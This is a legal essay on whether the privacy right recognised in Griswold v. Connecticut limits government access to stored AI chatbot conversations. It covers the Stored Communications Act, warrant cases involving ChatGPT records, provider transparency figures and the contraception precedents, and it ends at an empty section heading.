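# Griswold's right of privacy and government access to AI chat logs

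## AI chat records and how the government obtains them

In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the United States Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut ban on contraceptives. The Constitution does not mention a general right of privacy, but the Court inferred one from several of the Constitution's written guarantees. People now discuss similarly private matters, such as sex, illness, pregnancy and marital trouble, with AI chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and the companies that run them usually keep the text. American law has not settled whether *Griswold* limits the government's power to obtain that text or to have companies monitor chatbots for intimate uses. The answer depends largely on what the records contain and how investigators obtain them.

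### What a chat log contains

A chat log is the stored text of a user's prompts and the chatbot's replies, along with account data, including the user's name, email address, payment details, session times and internet addresses. The provider is the company that runs the chatbot and stores the log. Many chatbots have a memory that carries facts from one conversation to the next. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, points out that memory turns a transcript into a long-term profile, and that chatbots that can act for a user add a record of what the user did.

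A search query is usually a few words long, while a prompt is often a paragraph. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, by the lawyers Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), describes people reasoning aloud in their prompts and revealing their motives and state of mind. A search for the name of an abortion drug shows an interest in the drug, but a conversation about it may show who is pregnant, how far along the pregnancy is, who else knows and what the person has decided. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a 2026 conference panel, records the panelists' view that chats are arguably more sensitive than the cell phone location records that the Supreme Court protected in 2018. Many logs contain only things like recipes and spreadsheet formulas, but a demand for an account's full history covers any confidences as well.

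Anyone holding the user's unlocked phone can read the chat log, and on most consumer services so can the provider. Providers carry out safety monitoring, which is automated or human review of conversations for danger, crime or misuse. According to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), OpenAI runs software that flags possibly dangerous conversations, which its staff can then review. Some services prevent the provider from reading conversations, so it cannot easily hand them over. For example, in May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes conversations with its chatbot inside hardware that Meta itself cannot access. Christakis calls this the first mass-market case of confidentiality by design.

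### Subpoenas, court orders and warrants

Most constitutional rights, including those at issue here, restrict governments, not companies. A provider does not violate the Constitution merely by reading its users' chats or passing them on, though it may violate a statute or its own terms. The Fourth Amendment is the main constitutional limit on how the government gathers evidence. It forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and ordinarily requires a warrant for a search.

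Investigators who want records from a company use one of three kinds of legal process:

- A subpoena is a written demand for documents or testimony. A prosecutor or agency can usually issue one without asking a judge first, and the material need only be relevant to the investigation.
- A court order for stored records needs a judge's signature. The government must offer specific facts that give reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation.
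- A search warrant requires a judge to find probable cause, roughly a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe in particular terms what the government may search and take.

### Four routes to a log

The simplest way for police to obtain AI chat records is to take the user's phone or computer and open the app, without going through the provider. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism case in which, according to police, the suspect supplied the passcode and agreed to a search. Officers found conversations about the consequences of smashing windshields. Without consent, police generally need a warrant to search a phone.

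The government can also compel the provider to hand over records. Richard Kim, a former chief executive charged with defrauding investors in Zero Edge, learned in 2026 that prosecutors had a warrant for his ChatGPT records. Kim asked the court to quash it, arguing that the results would expose privileged work with defense counsel. Lee (2026) reported in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* that the judge at first told OpenAI not to respond. The judge then refused to quash the warrant but, according to Suarez and Mieczkowski, left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later.

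Providers sometimes report users to law enforcement without being asked. In a Palm Beach County, Florida, case, OpenAI contacted the FBI after a user, Darren Zhou, repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. Local police found that Zhou had been sending the woman anonymous messages. Zhou pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation, TechSpot reports. Federal law permits such disclosures in emergencies. There is a separate dispute over whether the monitoring that leads to them can ever count as monitoring by the government.

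A reverse warrant starts from a prompt, a place or a search term and requires a company to identify the matching users. Bloomberg Government's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) describes a 2023 demand for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican party headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google objected that the demand was "grossly overbroad." Courts disagree on whether the Fourth Amendment allows such warrants at all.

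#### The Palisades fire prosecution

The best-known American case to feature chat logs arose from the Los Angeles wildfires. Early on January 1, 2025, a small fire started on a hillside above Pacific Palisades. Firefighters thought they had put it out, but it smoldered underground among plant roots until strong winds revived it on January 7 as the Palisades Fire, one of the deadliest in California's history. The government charged Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, with setting the original fire.

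The ATF's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), sworn by an agent of the federal bureau that investigates arson, cites a ChatGPT exchange. While on the phone with 911 shortly after midnight, Rinderknecht typed a question into the ChatGPT app, asking whether a person was at fault if their cigarettes started a fire. The chatbot said yes and explained why. Rinderknecht captured the exchange in a screen recording on the same iPhone. The agent interpreted the recording as an attempt to fabricate an innocent explanation, because investigators had already ruled out a cigarette as the cause.

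The complaint also quotes much older prompts. In July 2024, Rinderknecht asked for a dystopian painting with a burning forest, a fleeing crowd and rich people laughing behind a gate. In November 2024, he told the chatbot that he had burned his Bible and felt "so liberated." The affidavit does not state whether agents took these prompts from the phone or from the provider. OpenAI did supply some information. Axios' *Palisades arson suspect allegedly used ChatGPT to create images of burning city* (2025) quotes the company's statement that it had answered "standard law enforcement requests" about Rinderknecht.

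The first trial ended in a mistrial in June 2026, with ten jurors for acquittal (Ding and Weber, 2026, *10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty*). A second federal jury convicted Rinderknecht on November 20 (Paoletto, 2026, *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire*). The chats' influence on the verdict is hard to judge because prosecutors also had phone location data and hillside camera footage. The 2024 prompts are the interesting part for privacy law because they concerned lawful acts. Rinderknecht asked for a picture and wrote about burning his own Bible, apparently in confidence, and months later both appeared in a federal charging document.

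#### The 2025 warrant for an unknown user

The other leading example ran in the opposite direction, with investigators starting from prompts and looking for the person who wrote them. Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that carried child sexual abuse material, and knew only an online username. While chatting with an undercover agent, the administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and quoted prompts and replies unrelated to the crime. In one prompt, the administrator asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*.

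According to the Congressional Research Service, the government obtained a warrant in September 2025 that described the account by the Sherlock Holmes prompt, the prompt's approximate date of April 18, 2025, and the chatbot's responses. The warrant ordered OpenAI to disclose the user's names, login credentials, session histories and internet addresses for that month. Pfefferkorn notes in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that the government also sought the user's other conversations and payment data, and that OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet.

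Lawyers disagree about how to classify this warrant. The Congressional Research Service offers it as an apparent example of a federal reverse warrant for chatbot data, while Suarez and Mieczkowski class it with ordinary targeted demands. Both labels partly fit, because the warrant had the form of a reverse warrant but pursued one person. Pfefferkorn thought it properly drawn because the account had to have sent one peculiar prompt and received two specific, lengthy replies, which made a false match very unlikely. The more worrying implication, which Pfefferkorn (2026) draws in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, is that if OpenAI can find one account from the wording of a prompt, it can presumably list every account that sent the same prompt. Searching for a prompt about how to end a pregnancy would identify a great many users, unlike the search for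 this one about Sherlock Holmes and Q.

### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal statute, governs when providers may or must give stored communications to the government. Section 2702 prohibits covered services from voluntarily disclosing the contents of communications, with exceptions. Section 2703 sets out how the government can compel disclosure.

Section 2703 distinguishes the contents of communications from account data. Contents are information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, which for a chatbot means the prompts and probably the replies. The government can use a subpoena to get basic subscriber details such as name, address, session times and means of payment, but it needs a court order or a warrant for more detailed account records.

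Contents get the strongest protection under the Stored Communications Act, but with a large exception. The government needs a warrant for communications stored for 180 days or less, but the Act lets it use a subpoena for older ones, as McCutcheon (2024) explains. According to Pell and Salgado's *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (2026), the exception on some readings also covers anything the user has already opened. Pell and Salgado want Congress to replace the whole scheme with a single warrant rule.

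In practice, the rules are stricter than the text of the Act. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *Warshak*, a case about email, that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for stored messages even where the Act does not, and large technology companies have since made that their policy. OpenAI (2026) accepts a subpoena for account data but requires a warrant or its equivalent for content. It says it will notify the user first unless the law forbids it or there are exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a vaguer policy. Pfefferkorn quotes the company as asking for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant."

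Under section 2703(f), investigators can also require a provider to preserve an account's data for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek the legal process they need to read it. If the user deletes a conversation after the data is preserved, investigators can still obtain it through that process.

#### Whether a chatbot is a covered service

All of this assumes that the Act applies to chatbots, which no court appears to have decided. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported decision squarely on whether a one-on-one conversation with a chatbot is a protected "electronic communication." The Act covers two kinds of business: electronic communication services, which let users send or receive communications, and remote computing services, which offer the public computer storage or processing. Congress had email and rented computer time in mind, but a chatbot user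 writes to the provider's machine rather than to another person.

The statutory wording supports coverage of AI chats. The definition reproduced in Open Casebook's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act* covers any transfer of writing, images or data "of any nature" over a wire or similar system, and it does not require a human recipient. Pfefferkorn adds that visiting a website also involves exchanging data with the owner's computer, and that courts have readily treated those exchanges as electronic communications for over twenty years. The government seems to agree, or at least acts as if it does. The affidavit behind the Sherlock Holmes warrant cited section 2703, and the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. Pfefferkorn concedes that the affidavit's citation may be boilerplate that an agent copied from an email case.

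The wording of section 2703 may also leave some chats unprotected. It protects material held by a remote computing service only if the provider lacks authority to access it for purposes beyond storage and processing. A company whose terms let it read chats to train models or look for misuse may fail that condition, and it would then have to qualify as a communication service. The panelists in Perkins Coie's account thought many chatbots probably qualify as both kinds of service, but acknowledged that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are dated.

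The Act is better read as covering prompts, because it defines a communication broadly. If courts held otherwise, no statute would require a warrant for prompts, and no federal law would bar a provider from disclosing them voluntarily. Only the Constitution and the company's own policy would protect the user.

### How often governments ask

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish counts of government demands every six months. These include content requests, for prompts, replies and files, and non-content requests, for account data. OpenAI's latest figures, on its *Trust & transparency* page, cover the first half of 2026, and Anthropic's latest report covers the second half of 2025.

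| Provider and period | Content | Non-content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose from 71 to 794 in eighteen months. In the second half of 2025, the company disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests it received, affecting 84 accounts. It did so for only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic answered both of the content requests it received and seven of the twenty requests for account data. These counts exclude national security demands because the law allows companies to report them only in wide bands. OpenAI's band for late 2025 was 0 to 249.

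These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of weekly users. They also leave out most of the information that goes from providers toward the police. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the clearinghouse that passes suspected child abuse material to law enforcement. Those reports came from the company's own detection efforts and outnumbered the government requests it received by about 160 to one.

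The constitutional question therefore has two parts. The first is whether *Griswold*'s right of privacy, or some other guarantee, limits the government's access to intimate chat logs that a provider already holds. The second is whether the government may forbid intimate uses of a chatbot, or get providers to monitor for them on its behalf.

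## How Griswold derived a right of privacy

The case began with a birth control clinic in New Haven that was open from November 1 to November 10, 1961. Estelle Griswold was executive director of the Planned Parenthood League of Connecticut, and C. Lee Buxton, a physician and professor at Yale's medical school, was the clinic's medical director. They advised married couples on how to prevent conception. They also examined the wives and prescribed contraceptives, usually for a fee, until the police arrested them.

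An 1879 Connecticut statute made it a crime to use "any drug, medicinal article or instrument" to prevent conception, punishable by a fine of at least $50, sixty days to a year in jail, or both. No Connecticut statute specifically banned selling contraceptives or giving advice about them. Prosecutors instead used the state's general accessory law, under which anyone who assists or counsels an offense is as guilty as the person who commits it. A trial court fined Griswold and Buxton $100 each, and the state's appeal courts affirmed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the convictions by seven votes to two in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965).

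### The earlier challenge and the patients' rights

Buxton had already tried to challenge the law without breaking it. In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), a U.S. Supreme Court case, he and several patients asked for a declaration that the ban was invalid. One couple, suing as Paul and Pauline Poe, had lost three infants to congenital abnormalities. Another patient, Jane Doe, was partially paralyzed after a pregnancy, and a second would have endangered her life.

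The Court dismissed the suits because it saw no real threat of prosecution. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for four justices, found only one recorded prosecution since 1879, a 1940 case against two doctors and a nurse, and noted that drugstores sold contraceptives openly. Justice William Brennan, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the real dispute was over birth control clinics and could wait until the state moved against one. The New Haven clinic opened less than five months later, and the arrests that followed created the kind of dispute Brennan had described.

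Connecticut convicted Griswold and Buxton of helping married couples use contraceptives, so their defense depended on the rights of patients who were not parties to the case. Courts usually require people to assert their own rights, and in 1943 the U.S. Supreme Court had turned away a Connecticut doctor who sued on his patients' behalf. In Griswold, the Court distinguished that case because the doctor had only wanted a declaration, whereas Griswold and Buxton had criminal convictions. It reasoned that people convicted of assisting an offense must be able to argue that the offense cannot constitutionally be a crime. The Court also thought the couples' rights would probably suffer unless someone in a confidential relationship with them could raise those rights.

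This ruling is somewhat relevant to chat logs because investigators usually serve their demands on the provider, while the privacy at stake is the user's. But the comparison is loose, because a provider that receives a warrant is not on trial for helping its users, and its relationship with them is less obviously confidential than a physician's relationship with patients.

### Douglas's argument

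Justice William O. Douglas wrote the Court's opinion. The most obvious basis for a ruling was the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. Under the doctrine of substantive due process, the Constitution's two Due Process Clauses protect some unwritten liberties no matter what procedure the government follows. In the early twentieth century, the Court had used this doctrine to strike down economic regulation, most notoriously in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), which invalidated a limit on bakers' working hours. By 1965 the Court had repudiated those decisions. Douglas declined to follow *Lochner* and wrote that the Court does not sit "as a super-legislature" to judge economic and social policy.

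#### Unwritten rights the Court already enforced

Douglas started with rights that the Constitution does not mention but the Supreme Court had protected. In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), the Court had struck down a state ban on teaching modern foreign languages to young children. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), it had struck down an Oregon law that required children to attend public schools. Douglas treated both as First Amendment cases. He reasoned that freedom of speech and of the press includes the freedom to read, receive information, inquire and teach, because "without those peripheral rights the specific rights would be less secure."

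The third precedent was *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which Alabama had demanded the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. The First Amendment does not mention a right of association, but the Court protected one, together with "privacy in one's associations," because exposure would probably deter people from belonging. Douglas concluded that the First Amendment has a "penumbra" that protects privacy from the government. A penumbra is an unwritten protection that courts infer from the Constitution's written guarantees because those guarantees would mean little without it. Of the precedents in the opinion, *NAACP* most resembles a dispute over chat logs, because the state wanted an organization's records and the Court refused to let it have them.

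Douglas's reading of the two education cases is weaker. In *Meyer*, the U.S. Supreme Court had relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's "liberty", which it took to include the rights to make contracts, marry and bring up children. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Meyer v. Nebraska*, the decision extended the *Lochner* line of cases beyond economics. *Pierce* relied mainly on *Meyer*, so Douglas was drawing on the doctrine that his own opinion had just set aside. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting in *Poe*, had defended resting both cases on due process liberty, but he gave Douglas's reading some support by conceding that the Court of 1961 would probably have relied on freedom of expression and conscience instead.

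#### The five amendments

Douglas then listed five amendments from the Bill of Rights. Four of them protect privacy in particular settings, and the other, the Ninth, concerns rights that the Constitution does not list.

| Amendment | What it guarantees | What it contributed to the argument |
|---|---|---|
| First | Freedom of speech, press and assembly | An implied right to associate with others in private |
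| Third | No soldiers in a house in peacetime without the owner's consent | Privacy of the home |
| Fourth | Security of "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures | Privacy from official intrusion |
| Fifth | No compelled testimony against oneself | A zone that a person need not open to the government |
| Ninth | The listing of some rights does not deny others that the people retain | Room for unlisted rights, though Douglas quoted it without comment |

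To link the Fourth and Fifth Amendments, Douglas quoted *Boyd v. United States* (1886), where the Court said that they protect "the sanctity of a man's home and the privacies of life." A footnote in *Griswold* gives the longer passage, which describes breaking down doors and rummaging through drawers as merely aggravating circumstances. In that passage, the essence of the offense is the invasion of a person's security, liberty and property, which includes forcing someone to hand over private papers for use as evidence. Because *Boyd* is about documents as much as houses, the quotation is useful to anyone arguing that *Griswold* covers written conversations.

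#### From the amendments to the bedroom

Douglas inferred from these materials that the specific guarantees in the Bill of Rights "have penumbras, formed by emanations from those ..." and that several of them create "zones of privacy." A zone of privacy is an area of life that these inferred protections shield from the government, and Douglas placed marriage inside one.

Douglas then objected to Connecticut's method. The state had banned the use of contraceptives instead of regulating their manufacture or sale, and he thought this did the greatest possible damage to the marriage relationship. Under an established First Amendment principle, a state may not pursue even a legitimate goal by means that "sweep unnecessarily broadly" into protected freedoms. Douglas asked whether police should be allowed to search "the sacred precincts of marital bedrooms" for signs of contraceptive use, and called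 the idea repulsive.

That passage is short because Douglas had developed the point four years earlier, in a dissent from the dismissal of *Poe*. There he objected to investigating couples for using contraceptives, as well as to punishing them. If a state can make using contraceptives a crime, he reasoned, it can enforce the law, and full enforcement would mean officers with search warrants in bedrooms. Even without a search, proving the offense would require an inquiry into a couple's sexual relations. A ban on selling contraceptives would be "quite different," he wrote, because states have long regulated trade.

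### Whether the inference works

The argument has six steps:

1. The Constitution protects some unwritten rights because the written ones would be insecure without them.
2. Several written guarantees protect privacy in particular settings.
3. Together, they protect a zone of privacy wider than any one of them covers.
4. Marital intimacy lies within that zone.
5. A ban on using contraceptives invades the zone by needlessly broad means.
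6. The ban is therefore unconstitutional.

The difficult inference is from step 2 to step 3, because something has to connect the specific guarantees to the general right. A criminal code that forbids burglary, trespass and peering through windows doesn't necessarily forbid every other way of disturbing people at home.

One possible connection is necessity, meaning that a written right would be worth little without the unwritten one. This fits *NAACP* well, because people who fear exposure will not join an unpopular group, and freedom of speech is much weaker without groups. It fits contraception poorly, because a ban on contraceptives does not make the rule against quartering soldiers any less valuable.

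The other possible connection is a shared purpose. If several guarantees all exist to keep the government out of private life, a court may protect private life against an intrusion that the drafters did not list. This argument is good only if the guarantees do share that purpose, the list of rights is incomplete, and there is some limit on how far the purpose extends. The Ninth Amendment is decent evidence that the list is incomplete. The argument is weakest on the limit, because Douglas established that marriage was inside the zone of privacy, mostly by appealing to its age and sanctity, but did not say where the zone ended.

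A claim about chat logs could use either version. The necessity version, which is close to the reasoning in *NAACP*, depends on whether people would stop seeking or exchanging information if the government could read their conversations. The shared-purpose version depends on whether intimate conversation belongs to the private life that the amendments protect, and *Griswold* is less helpful on that question.

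#### The word "penumbra"

The astronomer Johannes Kepler coined the word "penumbra" in 1604, from the Latin for "almost" and "shadow," to describe the partial shadow around the full one in an eclipse. Greely, in *A Footnote to "Penumbra" in Griswold v. Connecticut*, found the word in 97 federal court opinions before *Griswold*, nearly half of which quoted it from someone else. In the earliest, from 1871, Justice Stephen Field used it for the seven years that had to pass before the law presumed a missing naval captain dead. Henly (1987), in *Penumbra*, instead traces the legal metaphor to an 1873 article by Oliver Wendell Holmes, who usually used it to mean the gray area where a judge must draw a partly arbitrary line.

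Holmes came closer to Douglas's meaning in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), a case about wiretapping. He would have excluded the wiretap evidence but was not prepared to say that "the penumbra of the Fourth and Fifth Amendments" covered the defendant. Sirico (2011) considers this use similar to Douglas's because it describes how far an amendment extends beyond its words. So one of the earliest uses of "penumbra" in this constitutional sense was in a dispute about the government listening to private conversations.

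Greely notes that the word "penumbra" did not appear in the *Griswold* briefs or in the lower court's decision, so it was probably Douglas's own choice. It was an awkward choice because "emanations" suggests something given off by a source, like light, while a penumbra is a shadow. Rideout (2010), in *Penumbral Thinking Revisited*, suggests that Douglas may have broken the unspoken rules of metaphor even if the underlying concept was sound. That seems right, since the inference can be stated without the word. The inference's weakness is that it lacks a limit.

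### Other routes to the same result

Five justices, including Douglas, supported the Court's opinion. Three of them also signed a separate opinion by Justice Arthur Goldberg. Justices Harlan and Byron White agreed that the convictions should be reversed but did not adopt Douglas's reasoning.

#### Goldberg and the Ninth Amendment

James Madison proposed the Ninth Amendment to answer the objection that a bill of rights, by listing some rights, would imply that the people had no others. Goldberg argued that letting a state invade marital privacy merely because the first eight amendments do not name it would give the Ninth "no effect whatsoever." He treated the amendment as evidence that the "liberty" in the Due Process Clauses extends beyond the listed guarantees, not as an independent source of rights.

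Judges were to identify these additional rights by looking to the traditions and collective conscience of the people instead of their own opinions. A state could restrict a fundamental right only if it had a compelling reason and showed that the restriction was necessary. Connecticut said its ban discouraged extramarital affairs. Goldberg replied that the state already had laws against adultery and fornication, which could serve that purpose without intruding on every married couple.

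#### Harlan and due process

Harlan thought the Court was wrong to look for a basis for the right in the Bill of Rights. He wrote that the Due Process Clause "stands, in my opinion, on its own bottom," and that the test was whether a law violated basic values "implicit in the concept of ordered liberty."

Harlan made the full argument in his dissent in *Poe*, where he described liberty as "a rational continuum" rather than a set of isolated points marked out by the listed rights. In his view, judges determine what liberty protects by studying the balance the country has struck between individual freedom and the demands of society, including the traditions it has abandoned. He accepted that states may legislate on morality and did not call Connecticut's view of contraception irrational. He objected to enforcing that view with criminal charges, a public trial and testimony about a couple's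 sexual relations. The law's novelty settled the matter for him. Other states had restricted the distribution of contraceptives, but he could find no other state or nation that had made using them a crime.

Harlan also considered whether the ban invaded the home's privacy even though Connecticut could usually enforce it "without any physical intrusion whatever into the home." He answered that the Constitution protects the home because of the life people lead inside it, and that limiting the principle to physical entry by the police would sacrifice substance to form. His reasoning applies more easily to a conversation stored on a company's server than Douglas's image of a bedroom search does.

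But Harlan's version of the right had limits. He left adultery, fornication and homosexuality open to criminal inquiry "however privately practiced," because the law had traditionally forbidden them. He also acknowledged that, under the Constitution's rules on searches, officers may look for crimes committed at home. A user seeking to protect a chat log would have to show that history supports protecting this kind of conversation, which has been harder since *Dobbs* (2022), where the Court tied unwritten rights closely to history.

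#### White's test of means and ends

As White read the record, Connecticut's only justification for the law was preventing premarital and extramarital sex. He could not see how forbidding married couples to use contraceptives would help. The state did not ban possessing or importing contraceptives, people could readily buy them to prevent disease, and prosecutors had used the law mainly against clinics that advised married people. A ban limited to people in illicit relationships would have been no less effective. White also noted that poorer residents could not easily get private medical advice once the clinics closed.

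This is the narrowest of the four arguments, and the least useful for chat logs. Connecticut's law failed because it did so little to serve its stated purpose. A warrant for a suspect's conversations plainly helps investigate crime, so it would usually pass such a test.

### The dissents and the replies

Justices Hugo Black and Potter Stewart dissented, each joining the other's opinion. Stewart called the statute "an uncommonly silly law," and Black found it as offensive as the majority did, but both argued that the Constitution gave the Court no power to strike it down.

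Stewart objected that Douglas had cited six amendments, counting the Fourteenth, without saying which of them the law infringed. Connecticut had not quartered a soldier in anyone's house. "There has been no search, and no seizure," Stewart wrote, and nobody had been forced to testify against themselves. Stewart thought Madison had meant the Ninth Amendment to confirm that the federal government had limited powers, so using it to annul a state law contradicted its history. The people of Connecticut could repeal the statute themselves, and one chamber of their legislature had just voted to do so.

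Black objected to replacing the Constitution's words with "privacy," a term that judges can narrow as easily as they can broaden. The Fourth Amendment protects people whose property the police take openly as well as those whose secrets they uncover, so reducing it to privacy would protect less. "I like my privacy as well as the next one," Black wrote, but he accepted that the government may invade it unless a specific provision forbids that. His warning about the term matters to people who confide in chatbots because, if protection depends on privacy, a court can decide that a conversation held by a company is no longer private.

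Black's larger fear was a return to *Lochner*. He thought the due process and Ninth Amendment arguments both amounted to a power to veto any law that judges found unreasonable. He observed that the Court had no way to discover the people's collective conscience and could not even take a Gallup poll. The Constitutional Convention of 1787 had rejected proposals to give judges a share in vetoing unwise laws, and the Constitution could already be kept up to date by amendment.

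The other justices had answers to much of the dissenters' criticism. Harlan replied that specific clauses leave just as much room for a judge's personal views, citing recent decisions that had found a rule of "one person, one vote" in very general language. Goldberg pointed out that, by the dissenters' reasoning, a state could order every couple with two children to be sterilized, since no specific provision forbids that either. Douglas had argued in *Poe* that the *Lochner* Court was entitled to ask whether social legislation was constitutional but had applied the wrong standards.

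Stewart's list remains the best objection to the penumbra argument as Douglas wrote it. It shows that the law did not directly breach any of the guarantees Douglas cited, and he never fully explained why guarantees that the law did not breach individually should invalidate it together. Harlan avoids this problem by admitting that judges must decide which unwritten liberties matter. His approach is more candid, but for the same reason it is more open to Black's complaint about judicial power.

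Both dissenters, Black and Stewart, thought the First Amendment would probably have protected Griswold and Buxton if they had only given advice. But Griswold and Buxton also examined patients and supplied contraceptives, which the dissenters classed as conduct. A conversation with a chatbot about contraception consists entirely of words, so even these justices, who rejected a right of privacy, would have been suspicious of a law that punished it. They were discussing punishment for speech, though, not access to a record of it.

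### What the Court held

The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not make it a crime for married couples to use contraceptives and therefore may not punish people for helping them do so. Justice Douglas contrasted the ban on use with ordinary regulation of manufacture and sale. The ruling protects decisional privacy, the freedom to make intimate choices without a government ban. It applied only to married couples until the Court extended the right to unmarried people seven years later.

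The remarks about searches, however, are dicta, meaning statements that were not necessary to the decision. Later courts may find them persuasive but do not have to follow them. No one in the case had challenged a warrant, a subpoena or a demand for patients' files, and Douglas raised the bedroom search as a hypothetical to show what was wrong with the ban. The footnote from *Boyd* is also dicta. *NAACP v. Alabama* did decide a dispute over records, but its authority as precedent does not depend on *Griswold*.

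The holding limits searches indirectly, because a state that cannot make contraceptive use a crime cannot show probable cause for a warrant to look for proof of it, whether in a bedroom or a chat log. But *Griswold* did not decide whether police investigating some other offense may read the same intimate material, or whether the Constitution protects informational privacy, which is freedom from government collection or disclosure of personal facts. The Court took up the question of informational privacy in *Whalen v. Roe* (1977).

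## The argument that Griswold covers intimate AI conversations

*Griswold* would protect chat logs only if it limited government demands for records as well as bans on conduct. No court, filed brief or published article appears to have applied it to chat logs directly. The closest is an anonymous web page, *Penumbral privacy spine*, which sketches a "Griswold shield" argument that treats an AI system's context window, the text the system can draw on during a conversation, as a zone of privacy. The page describes itself as a demonstration and not legal advice. Anyone making the argument in court would have to build it from the Supreme Court's contraception cases and privacy scholarship, much of which is older than today's chatbots.

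The argument has four premises. First, the privacy that *Griswold* protected already included an outside adviser. Second, later cases extended the right to individuals and applied it to restrictions on sellers. Third, the amendments that Justice Douglas cited protect the kinds of things a chat log contains. Fourth, fear of exposure can stop people from making a lawful choice, much as a ban can. If all four hold, a government demand for intimate chats burdens a protected choice, so the government needs a compelling reason and a narrow request.

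### The adviser in Griswold

The couples in *Griswold* had discussed contraception with an organization, a clinic that usually charged a fee, but the U.S. Supreme Court still placed their decision within the zone of privacy. Douglas wrote that the ban operated on "an intimate relation of husband and wife and their physician's role" in it.

Someone who asks a chatbot which contraceptives are safe to take with an epilepsy drug is asking the kind of question that people took to the clinic in *Griswold*. The case therefore supports the modest claim that consulting a service about an intimate decision does not by itself allow the government to control that decision. It does not settle whether Connecticut could have subpoenaed the clinic's files.

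### From married couples to individuals and sellers

The Court extended the right beyond marriage in *Eisenstadt v. Baird* (1972). William Baird had lectured on contraception at Boston University and handed a young woman a package of contraceptive foam. Under Massachusetts law this was a felony carrying up to five years in prison. The law let married people get contraceptives by prescription to prevent pregnancy but barred single people from getting them for that purpose. Anyone could get them to prevent disease.

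The Court ruled for Baird. Justice Brennan wrote that a married couple "is not an independent entity with a mind and heart of its own." The right of privacy therefore belonged to "the individual, married or single," and protected the decision whether to have a child from unwarranted government intrusion. The ruling matters for chatbots because most people use them alone.

In Eisenstadt v. Baird, Massachusetts argued that Baird could not assert the rights of single people because he was neither a doctor nor a pharmacist and had no professional relationship with the woman to whom he gave contraceptive foam. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the law's effect on single people mattered more than their relationship with Baird. By similar reasoning, an AI provider that receives a demand for its users' chats might be able to assert their rights, even though it is not their doctor.

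The other part is a footnote to the sentence about the individual. In it, Brennan quoted a passage from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *Olmstead*, the 1928 wiretapping case, which said that the Constitution's makers sought to protect Americans in "their beliefs, their thoughts, their emotions and their sensations." So Brennan supported a right concerning contraception with a passage written about government wiretapping.

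*Eisenstadt* is a weaker precedent than its language suggests. Only four of the seven participating justices joined the opinion, and it relied on the Equal Protection Clause, which requires states to treat people in similar situations alike. Brennan reasoned that single people must have the same rights to contraceptives as married people, without deciding what those rights were.

The Court went further in *Carey v. Population Services International* (1977). New York allowed only pharmacists to sell contraceptives to people aged 16 or over, banned sales to anyone younger and prohibited advertising them. A mail-order company in North Carolina challenged the law and won. Writing for the Court, Brennan said that *Griswold* "may no longer be read as holding only" that a state cannot forbid a married couple to use contraceptives. He read it as protecting individual decisions about childbearing.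 Restricting distribution burdened those decisions, so the state had to show that its law served a compelling interest and was narrowly drawn. Adults in New York could still buy contraceptives at any pharmacy, but Brennan objected that the pharmacist-only rule reduced "the opportunity for privacy of selection and purchase," among other things.

*Carey* is the best precedent for this part of the argument because it protected customers dealing with a distant company. But its reasoning is narrower than many summaries suggest. Justice Brennan wrote that there was no independent right of access to contraception, and he protected access because people cannot exercise the right to decide whether to have children without it. *Access to Contraception* (2024), a law journal article, instead describes a fundamental right to privacy that includes access to contraception.

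An advocate would say the same of confidential advice. The argument is plausible for a teenager or an abused spouse who has nobody else to ask, but less convincing for someone who could easily ask a doctor. Still, the Supreme Court struck down New York's law even though people could buy contraceptives at pharmacies.

Brennan also added a footnote limiting the strict test to laws that burden the decision to prevent conception or end a pregnancy, not every law that affects sexual freedom. And *Carey* relied heavily on *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the abortion decision that the Court overruled in *Dobbs*. *Dobbs* left the contraception cases in place, but a court would still have good grounds to read *Carey* narrowly.

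### What the amendments protect in a chat log

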